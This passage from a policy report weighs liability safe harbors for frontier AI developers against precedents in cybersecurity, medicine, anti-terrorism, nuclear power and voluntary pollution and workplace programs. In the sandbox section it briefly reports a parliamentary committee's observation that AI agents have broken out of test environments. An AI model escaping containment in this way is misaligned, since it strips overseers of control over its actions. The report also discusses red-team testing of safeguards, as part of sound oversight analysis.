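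Making successful changes permanent would also reduce the advantage, since everyone could then use the new rule. The UK plans to do this, although Carr (2026) doubts that it can happen quickly (*The Regulating For Growth Bill*).

### Would a sandbox work for frontier models?

Doctronic's trial is limited to one task, 191 drugs and the residents of one state. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes this contrast between frontier AI and tools built for a specific task. A sandbox could test a medical chatbot built on a frontier model, but success with prescriptions would reveal little about whether the same model could help someone make a toxin.

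Consent is another difficulty. Doctronic's patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI system before they use it, but the people killed with the help of Halden's model in the earlier example had never used it. A short trial would also probably not include a catastrophe, even if the model were dangerous, because catastrophes should be rare. A regulator can end a prescription service overnight but cannot recall a model whose weights are public. The committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, so even a private trial may not stay contained.

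A supervised trial for frontier models would have to look more like a staged release. The developer would give the government access before launch, then offer the model to a small group of vetted users, and release it more widely only after it passed agreed tests. The committee found that the UK government has no legal power to demand pre-launch access and relies on voluntary cooperation. The UK could offer developers little in return for access through a sandbox, because it has no law on frontier AI safety to relax.

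## Have liability protections made other industries safer?

Governments have traded legal protection for safety measures in cybersecurity, medicine, counterterrorism and nuclear power. Some of these bargains are decades old, so there is evidence on who accepts such offers and who pays after an accident. There is much less evidence on whether they prevented accidents.

### Cybersecurity programs

The closest precedent for the AI bills is an Ohio law from 2018. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defense if it writes and follows a cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. These frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, FedRAMP's framework and the ISO 27000 standards. The program must suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes,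 the business has a year to update its program.

No agency approves the program in advance. After a breach, the business has to prove that its program was good enough. If it succeeds, the defense defeats tort claims that poor security caused the breach, but it doesn't block contract claims or penalties from regulators.

Other states have copied the idea but changed the reward, as Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) and Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) explain. Suppose hackers steal the card numbers of a chatbot's subscribers, including Ann Doyle's, and she sues the developer for poor security. Her prospects depend on the state:

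- In Ohio, she loses if the developer proves that it had a qualifying program and followed it.
- Utah's 2021 law also accepts a reasonable program that the company designed itself, but the company loses the defense if it knew of the threat and did nothing about it.
- Connecticut's 2021 law lets her recover her losses. It only protects the developer from punitive damages, and not if it was grossly negligent.
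- Texas also limits only punitive damages, and since September 2025 has offered this to businesses with fewer than 250 employees.
- Tennessee's 2024 law lets her sue alone but bars a class action unless the developer was at least grossly negligent.

Tennessee's ban on class actions doesn't require companies to have a security program, and neither does a similar Nebraska law from 2025. Few people will sue alone over a stolen card number, so such a ban may be worth more to a company than Ohio's defense, which does require a security program.

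Iowa made the opposite mistake. According to Quinn Emanuel's reading of its 2023 law, a company qualifies only if its program costs at least as much as the largest loss it would probably suffer. To qualify under a similar rule, the developer in the earlier example would have to spend $500 million to prevent an accident with at most a 10% chance of happening.

Ohio's legislature expected its law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts resolve others quickly. Both effects could save litigation costs even if breaches stayed as common as before. In 2024, the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that his state's version would encourage businesses to do the minimum to protect customers' data.

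It is hard to find evidence on how many companies adopted a framework because of these laws, how often defendants have won cases by relying on one, or whether breaches fell. Hudgins (2021), in *As States Offer Data Breach ‘Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive*, reported lawyers' predictions that some companies would ignore the offer because complying was too much work.

Economists could compare data breaches in states that adopted a safe harbor with those in states that did not, before and after each law. They have used this method to study laws that make companies disclose breaches, with mixed results. It would be harder to apply to safe harbors because a national company has customers in many states. If only a few states offer a safe harbor, the company still faces most of the same lawsuits, and its security may not change even if safe harbors would work when widely adopted.

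The defense may also not cover the most expensive claims. Quinn Emanuel lists a $350 million settlement by Alphabet among the large data breach cases of 2024. Investors brought that case as a securities suit, so a defense to state tort claims would not have affected it.

A federal law signed in January 2021 offers health care companies a smaller reward. When the Department of Health and Human Services investigates a hospital or insurer over the security of patient records, it must consider whether the organization had followed recognized security practices for the previous 12 months. If so, the department may reduce a fine or end an audit early. Like the EU's rule on fines for companies that signed its code of practice, the law does not fix the size of the reduction, and it does not affect patients' lawsuits. AI legislators could usefully borrow the 12-month rule, because it prevents a company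 from qualifying by adopting a framework the week after a breach. But it is unclear how often the department has been more lenient.

### Doctors who follow guidelines

The evidence is better in medicine, because several US states have tried protecting doctors who follow clinical guidelines. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) reviewed the results for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

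Maine ran the best-documented experiment, a five-year project authorized in 1990. Doctors in four specialties could join, and those who followed an approved guideline gained an affirmative defense. Participation ranged from 58% of anesthesiologists to 90% of obstetricians and gynecologists. But the 22 guidelines covered only 3–4% of medical practice in the state, and after five years participating doctors had used the defense in only one reported claim.

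Evaluators compared obstetric care in Maine with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Doctors in the project improved more than the others at following the guidelines on fetal distress (signs of trouble in a baby during labor). They also kept better records of their compliance, as expected given that they might need to prove it in court. The project had no effect on the rate of cesarean sections, which fell at least as much in the comparison groups. The evaluators did not measure whether babies were healthier.

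Only one in five doctors reported changing how they practiced, and many said they were already following the guidelines. The scheme mostly attracted doctors who already met its standard, as in the worked example where only the careful developer joined.

Florida began trying a similar defense for cesarean sections in 1994. Only 20% of obstetricians joined, and by January 1998 the evaluators knew of none who had used the defense.

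### The Oregon study

*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, estimated what a safe harbor would have done in Oregon, which did not pass one. Reviewers reexamined malpractice claims that had closed between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that a safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of 266 claims.

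Accounts of the study give different percentages because they use different totals. AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, a page of project summaries from the federal agency that funded the work, lists 907 claims examined. The 266 claims were apparently a subset that the reviewers studied more closely. The numbers of claims are easier to follow than the percentages. Most of them come from two doctors who wrote about the study, Ubel (2014) and Flansbaum (2015), in *Are safe harbors the answer to medical malpractice?*.

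| Finding | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| An existing guideline applied | 133 |
| The doctor had followed it | 68 |
| Following it might have contributed to the injury | 6 |
| A safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor | 3 |
| The doctor had not followed it | 65 |
| Following it would probably have prevented the injury | 41 |
| The patient would probably have won if she could have used the guideline against the doctor | 14 |

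The safe harbor would have made so little difference partly because no guideline covered most of the situations that led to claims. Doctors who had followed a guideline also usually won without the safe harbor, and only three of the 68 would have gained anything from it.

A rule that also let patients use the guidelines to prove carelessness would have affected more cases. Under such a rule, 14 patients would probably have won, nearly five times the number of doctors who would have benefited. The AI proposals generally let only the developer benefit.

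The most encouraging result is that 41 of the 65 patients whose doctors departed from a guideline would probably have escaped injury if the doctors had followed it. Ubel concludes that a safe harbor might improve care by focusing doctors on guidelines. The study shows that the guidelines were good, but it doesn't show that legal protection would make more doctors follow them. In a survey of Oregon health care providers for the same project, 82% agreed that a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more closely. But when Maine surveyed doctors who had practiced under a safe harbor, only 20% said it had led them to change anything. The Maine figure is better evidence because it concerns what doctors did rather than what they expected to do, though it is also self-reported.

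Six of the 68 doctors who followed a guideline may have injured their patients by doing so, and a safe harbor also protects people who follow bad advice. Doctors can examine a patient and decide that a guideline doesn't fit, but a developer following a checklist for a new kind of model has less experience for judging when the checklist is wrong.

### Would the Oregon result hold for AI?

An AI safe harbor would probably change more lawsuits than Oregon's would have, because doctors start with more protection than AI developers. Courts judge doctors largely by what other competent doctors do, but under the rule in the tugboat case, a jury can find that a whole industry was careless.

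Hall (2025), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, explains that the American Law Institute's new summary of malpractice law lets a jury clear a doctor for following an authoritative guideline, without an expert witness, although the patient can still rebut this evidence. A patient can't prove carelessness merely by showing that the doctor departed from one guideline, because several treatments may be reasonable and guidelines often describe ideal care. Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, two lawyers who represent injured patients, consider it unfair that guidelines help doctors more than patients. Hall replies that the difference follows from the patient's burden of proof.

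AI development has no comparable professional standards that bind a jury. If Halden pointed to a voluntary framework today, the families could argue that the framework itself was inadequate. A safe harbor would block that argument, so it would help Halden more than it would help a doctor in Oregon, but it would also harm victims more.

Some evidence suggests that changing the legal standard of care affects how doctors behave. Insurance Journal (2014) describes research by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena on states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard. Quality of care improved in states where this raised the standard and did not fall where it lowered the standard. The study did not test a safe harbor, since doctors remained liable, but it suggests that a demanding standard can improve care when patients can still sue over failures to meet it.

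### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared that one failure of a security product could lead to ruinous lawsuits. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which offers two levels of liability protection to sellers of anti-terrorism products and services, such as explosives detectors and stadium security.

The first level is designation. The Department of Homeland Security reviews evidence that the technology works and tells the seller how much liability insurance to buy. If the technology fails in a terrorist attack, the seller's total liability cannot exceed that amount, and victims cannot collect punitive damages. The department cannot require so much insurance that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price.

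Suppose the department requires $100 million of insurance for an explosives detector, and an attack causes $300 million of harm for which the seller would otherwise be liable. Victims could collect up to $100 million from the seller and would have to seek the remaining $200 million from other sources.

Certification is the stronger level of protection. The department reviews the design and decides whether the product will perform as intended and is safe to use. If it certifies the product, the seller is presumed to have the same defense as a contractor that builds equipment to the government's specifications. Victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when giving the department information. Certification therefore comes close to immunity for a seller that was honest with the department, and the required insurance may never pay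 out.

SB 3444 would have given similar protection to developers whose safety work nobody had reviewed. The SAFETY Act also directs the department to consider whether a product would probably stay off the market without protection. This helps the department avoid rewarding companies for what they would have done anyway. Frontier developers already release their models without a safe harbor, so many of them would struggle to pass such a test.

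Courts have barely tested the protection. In 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed dozens of people at a concert. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, sued victims the following year, arguing that the act barred their claims because the concert's security contractor had certification. MGM settled for up to $800 million, most of it from insurers, before the courts ruled on its argument.

The act's purpose was to get security products onto the market. Even good sales data would not show whether the products stopped attacks, because attacks are rare and a deterred attack leaves no record. A safe harbor for AI catastrophes would be just as hard to evaluate by its results.

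### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability but requires the industry to fund compensation up to the cap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures as of July 2025.

1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident causes more harm than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
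3. If that is still not enough, a court can add up to 5% to each owner's share, or about $750 million in total.

The three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress has committed only to consider further relief. The limit could prove far too low, since the Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including cleanup, at more than $100 billion. Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065.

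In the most serious accidents, operators also have to give up some of their usual defenses, including the argument that they were not at fault. Victims can collect only up to a limit, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

The system's largest test came in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private coverage then available. The early payments were fast, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

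### Did the liability cap make reactors safer?

The cap itself probably gave owners little reason to prevent harm to the public. If an accident at one reactor cost $10 billion, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the pool would divide the other $9.5 billion among 95 reactors. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay $100 million, or 1% of the harm, the same as the owner of any other reactor, whatever its safety record.

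Sharing the cost of an accident gives plant owners a reason to watch each other. But the industry didn't create a body to inspect its own plants until 1979, after Three Mile Island and four years after Congress approved the shared pool. The accident seems to have been the stronger motive.

Reactor owners also have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, and the commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to stabilize and clean up each site. An AI developer's property is much less at risk, since Halden, for example, would still have its model after someone used it to help make a toxin.

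Above all, nobody can operate a commercial reactor without a federal license. The government reviews the design, sends inspectors and can order a plant to shut down. Every American power reactor has had both the licensing system and the liability system, so researchers can't compare plants that had both with plants that had only one. In its own account, the NRC credits the act with encouraging private investment, not with preventing accidents.

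Kierans and colleagues nevertheless see Price-Anderson as a model for AI. They propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices and that certified developers have their liability capped. The nuclear case is poor evidence that a cap would attract volunteers, because reactor owners needed a license, and so had to follow safety rules, with or without a cap.

The nuclear system's rule on harm caused by third parties fits AI better. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for such harm if its security was inadequate, and they would apply the same principle to developers whose models other people misuse. Ball's framework would protect developers from most claims over such misuse.

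### Who would pay Halden's victims?

The Halden case best shows the difference between a cap backed by a fund and simple immunity. Suppose Halden was careless but not reckless, and courts would award $10 million for each of the 150 deaths, or $1.5 billion in total. For the SAFETY Act, assume the government required $200 million of insurance. For Price-Anderson, assume the pool has five developers, and each company has the same limits as the nuclear system sets per reactor, without the 5% surcharge.

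| Rule | Would the families have to prove carelessness? | What they could collect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary negligence law | Yes | $1.5 billion, if Halden could pay |
| SB 3444 | Carelessness would not be enough | Nothing |
| SAFETY Act, designation | Yes | $200 million |
| SAFETY Act, certification | Carelessness would not be enough | Nothing, if Halden was honest with its reviewers |
| Price-Anderson | No, in the most serious accidents | $1.29 billion |

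The certification row is generous to Halden, since a government reviewer would probably have rejected its one-day test.

With five developers, the shared pool would add only $790 million to the $500 million of insurance. The nuclear pool is large because it includes 95 reactors. An AI version would need much higher limits for each company. A developer might object to insuring a careless competitor, which would be useful if it led developers to demand real safety standards from one another.

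Most AI bills that offer liability protection don't include a fund. Neither SB 3444 nor the early versions of SB 813 required developers to carry insurance. A legislature could add that requirement without changing anything else. An insurer with money at stake would also have a reason to ask how Halden tested its models.

### What the precedents leave open

Of the schemes that tied liability protection to a safety standard, only Maine's has evidence of a direct improvement in careful conduct, and only in one part of obstetrics. Even there, nobody checked whether patients benefited. Proof is lacking partly because the experiments were small. Serious injuries are rare, so a small project would need many years to detect a change and could miss a worthwhile one.

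A safe harbor for AI could still work. Most doctors in these experiments had little to gain, because they were already winning the cases the rule was supposed to help them win. AI developers face more uncertainty and might do more to escape it. But the record of Ohio's cybersecurity law does not prove that legal protection makes an industry safer, and neither does that of the Price-Anderson Act.

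## Do voluntary programmes change conduct or reward box-ticking?

The evidence on voluntary programs for pollution and workplace safety is better than the evidence on liability protections, because emissions, violations or injuries are recorded at thousands of sites every year. These programs usually reward companies with a better reputation and fewer inspections, so they show how companies respond to rewards in general, not to safe harbors. Some programs improved conduct, while others mostly rewarded box-ticking, in which companies meet a standard's formal requirements without reducing the risk it addresses.

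### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that since 2017, hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% and the intensity of sulfur oxide emissions by 39% at companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program. These figures can't show what the program achieved, because some of the decline might have happened without it. For example, a plant that switched from coal to gas to save money would have cut its sulfur emissions whether or not it was a member.

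If members cut their emissions from 100 tons to 80 while similar outsiders cut theirs from 100 to 75, the difference suggests that the program achieved nothing, or even slowed its members' cuts. A before-and-after comparison of members alone would attribute the 20-ton cut to the program.

Companies choose whether to join voluntary programmes, so members may differ from outsiders. Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt workplaces with good safety systems from routine inspections. OSHA has reported that members' injury rates are about half the average for their industries. But a workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to qualify for full membership, so members would look safer even if joining changed nothing.

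Selection can also make a helpful program look useless, because companies with bad reputations have more to gain from a respectable label and so more reason to join. Both kinds of selection have affected research on voluntary programs, and the best studies try to correct for them.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association required all its members to adopt six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities rather than results. One required an "ongoing reduction of wastes" without fixing an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

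King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. When the study came out in 2000, members still assessed their own progress without required outside verification, and the industry association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

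The study covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox took emissions from a federal register and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit that year, and subtracted this from what it actually emitted:

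relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Large companies, well-known companies and companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members, so it was important to compare how fast companies improved rather than how clean they were. None of the statistical models showed that membership helped. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in models that compared each company only with itself over time, but those models relied on the relatively few companies that joined or left during the study.

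The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, so a before-and-after study of the members would probably have made the program look successful. After 1990, non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, it had a benefit that would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

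A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by outsiders. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the gap equalled more than three years of average reductions. To correct for selection, the study used facts that predict membership but should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This correction fails if long-standing members differed from outsiders in some other way that affected pollution, which is possible.

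King and Lenox argue that joining might make a company worse because membership worked like informal insurance. After an accident, a company could cite the program as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. A safe harbor would give companies a legal right to that defense.

The poor results apply to the program as it was before outside certification of members became mandatory in 2005. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security program required outside verification. The American Chemistry Council now counts nearly 1,200 facilities under third-party audit.

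### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Like its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a management system but doesn't limit the harm a company may do. Outside auditors can certify that a facility meets the standard. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and passing the first audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

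Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 American facilities that were certified by the end of 2001 with 3,558 that were not. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean air rules. To correct for selection, they estimated how likely each facility was to seek certification, given its past violations, inspections, emissions, size and location, and used this estimate when comparing compliance records.

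Certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 days to 52. The result also depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Before adjustment, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The adjusted figure implies that, without certification, the certified facilities would have had worse records than the rest. That is plausible, because facilities with mixed records were more likely to seek certification than those that always or never complied.

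Potoski and Prakash think outside audits discouraged facilities from adopting the standard only on paper, while the management system caught violations that came from ignorance of the rules. They tested neither explanation directly. They also warn that the standard might not work if binding regulation were weaker. That warning matters for ISO/IEC 42001 because few inspectors visit AI developers, whereas clean air inspectors already visited these facilities and could punish violations.

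The same study also examined legal protection, which about 25 states gave to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in their own audits. Facilities in those states were not significantly more likely to get certified, and they spent about six percentage points more of their time out of compliance, or 22 days a year. The laws may not have caused this, since states with poor compliance may have been more likely to pass them. But the result does not support the idea that legal protection encourages better conduct.

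### When companies police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities that committed to doing this. In their early results, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of them. Toffel and Short found clear improvement among facilities with clean records, but no evidence of it among those with a troubled history.

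Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies keep their promises to self-regulate. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had complied poorly in the past.

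These findings create a problem for programs that reward members with less scrutiny. Self-policing worked best under heavy surveillance, yet regulators responded to it by reducing surveillance. A safe harbor could have the same flaw, because it reduces the threat of lawsuits as soon as a developer promises to be careful. The findings also suggest that a voluntary scheme would do the least to improve careless developers, although Potoski and Prakash found a slightly smaller benefit among facilities with perfect records than among all facilities. The program they studied had outside auditors, which may explain why their result differs, but the gap between their two estimates is also small enough to be chance.

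Companies that reported their own violations to the EPA tended to report minor ones, more often failures to file reports than excess emissions. Texas's AI law, which protects companies that discover their own violations, could attract similar disclosures.

### What official audits found

Under OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, unlike Responsible Care, government staff visit a workplace before admitting it, return periodically and can remove it. But the number of sites more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, and in 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified workplaces took part. Some sites had stayed in the program after serious safety failings there contributed to deaths. OSHA had also set no goals for judging whether the program worked.

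The EPA ran a similar scheme, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. To qualify, a facility needed a good compliance record, an environmental management system and a set of promised improvements. Members received public recognition and a lower priority for routine inspections. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their promises. Most of the 30 had good records on compliance and toxic releases, but some did not, and their presence devalued the label for the other members.

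A facility may miss its target despite acting in good faith. One that promises to cut its waste by 30% and manages 20% has done more than one that promises 5% and achieves it. If the EPA had expelled every member that fell short, the others would have learned to promise less, as Halden's lawyers would under the Illinois bill. An agency can avoid this by comparing a member's results with the industry's as well as with its own targets.

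### What separates success from failure

Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary programs work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find these programs cut pollution, while others find them ineffective or harmful. Much of the disagreement may reflect differences between the programs.

| Program | Who checked members? | What happened to members that fell short? | Main finding |
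| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, before outside certification | Members graded themselves | No expulsions by 2000 | No improvement over outsiders, perhaps worse |
| ISO 14001 | Usually outside auditors, every year | Possible loss of certificate, but weak sanctions | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |
| EPA self-policing | Mainly the facilities, with regulators in the background | Ordinary penalties | Improvement among those with clean records |
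| Voluntary Protection Programs | OSHA | Removal, which OSHA applied unevenly | Benefit unproven |
| Performance Track | EPA | Possible removal | 2 of 30 sampled members met all their promises |

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Nuclear power is the usual example. According to King and Lenox, the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees considers the institute highly successful, but every American plant was subject to both bodies, so nobody can separate their effects.

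Outside checks do not guarantee success. OSHA had inspectors and the power to expel members, but it used them inconsistently. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that auditors may be too lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. The evidence favors programs in which an informed outsider checks what members do and a regulator is willing to act on the result, but it comes from a handful of programs that differed in many other ways.

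### How courts come to accept a policy as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights laws, which banned discrimination without explaining in detail what compliance required. Employers created equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. Some of these changed how managers treated people, but others were symbolic measures that looked like compliance and left the workplace much as it was.

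In Edelman's account, these symbolic policies then changed the law. Human resources staff and lawyers presented them as good practice, other employers copied them, and judges began to treat having them as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Edelman and several colleagues tested this on 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such policies increasingly often. Some of the employers probably had effective policies, so not every deferential decision was wrong, but it is a mistake to infer fair treatment from the policy alone.

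Sexual harassment law shows how a legal defense can reward box-ticking. In 1998, the US Supreme Court gave employers an affirmative defense to some claims that a supervisor had harassed a worker. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. If a company has a good written policy but gives the worst shifts to people who complain, a worker who knows this may stay silent. She may then lose her case if the judge accepts the policy as proof of care and regards her silence as unreasonable. A more careful judge would check how the company had treated workers who complained before.

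The Supreme Court's test at least allows the judge to look beyond the document. A badly drafted safe harbor could prevent this by making the document the condition for protection, as Illinois's SB 3444 would have done with Halden's protocol. The RISE Act would partly copy the other half of the process Edelman described, because it would measure a developer's model card against those of its peers.

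A legislature could avoid rewarding box-ticking by requiring a developer to prove that its safety policy worked in practice. For example, the developer could show the dangerous answers its testers found and the changes it made in response.

### New York City's missing hiring audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the first law requiring bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law is mandatory, but it often works like a voluntary program because employers have so much freedom to decide whether it covers them.

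For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Some of the 95% of employers may not have broken the law. They may not have used such software, or they may have sent the notice by email or put the audit where the students could not find it. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can usually conclude that the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, a situation that *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance".

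Nearly all the published audits reported a ratio above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum in discrimination cases. If software recommends 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8. Perhaps most hiring software meets this test, or perhaps employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them or kept their audits private. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a very low ratio and still comply.

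Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audits. The city can fine a violator up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit might help someone bring a discrimination suit that costs the employer more. *Null Compliance* points out that no federal agency offers a safe harbor for these audits. A safe harbor that protected only the published audit, and not the discrimination itself, might lead more employers to publish.

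More audits have since appeared. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected the 44 public reports they knew of by November 2024, which covered 116 audits. But official enforcement did little to explain why other audits were missing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The city has promised to improve (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

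### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The government created no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

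Researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its models or protected its model weights against theft by insiders. Two of them scored each company separately and agreed on about 76% of the answers, then settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored 13%.

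The companies did best where publicity helps sell a product. For example, all 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their attack testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence, not conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but kept the details secret scored zero, though such secrecy is sometimes sensible. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Other scores were too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its work with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

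The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes safety guidance, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The forum may have helped its members, but large companies with many safety staff were also more likely to join, so selection could explain some of the gap. The study can't show whether any of the 16 did more because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they have done under each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

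In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed progress on testing models, watermarking and safety research, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

### Do frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks?

A developer can publish a safety framework without following it, and follow it without reducing risk, as Halden did. An assessor can identify vague commitments by reading the framework, but checking whether the developer kept its commitments also requires records of what happened before the release, which often only the company has.

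A dispute from February 2026 shows that compliance can be hard to judge even when the relevant documents are public. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but was confident that it had complied with California's law on safety frameworks. The watchdog could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. But publishing them did not resolve the ambiguity, and a company that interprets its own ambiguous promise has the same freedom as New York's employers.

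The EU's code of practice has the advantage that its signatories did not write their commitments alone, and the Commission can ask them for evidence. But signing proves only that a company has promised to comply. To judge whether signatories follow the code, the Commission would need to compare the evaluations they promised with their test records, including for releases that went well.

Measuring the effect on risk would be even harder. An evaluator could attack each developer's safeguards in the same way before and after it adopted a framework, then compare the change with the change at developers that have no framework. But most leading Western developers already have frameworks, and state laws now require many companies to have them, so few comparable developers remain without one, whereas King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies to study.

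## How could anyone check that a developer has earned the reward?

Voluntary programs have tended to work better when an informed outsider checked the members. An outsider checking an AI developer would have to answer four questions, each requiring a different kind of access.

1. Did the developer write adequate rules? Anyone can form a first opinion from the published safety framework. A firmer answer takes the unredacted version and enough expertise to compare it with what other developers do.
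2. Did it follow them? The checker needs internal records, such as test logs and notes of the decision to release a model, and a chance to interview staff.
3. Do the safeguards work? The checker has to attack the model, preferably before release. Testing it with the safeguards switched off also shows what it could do for someone who got past them.
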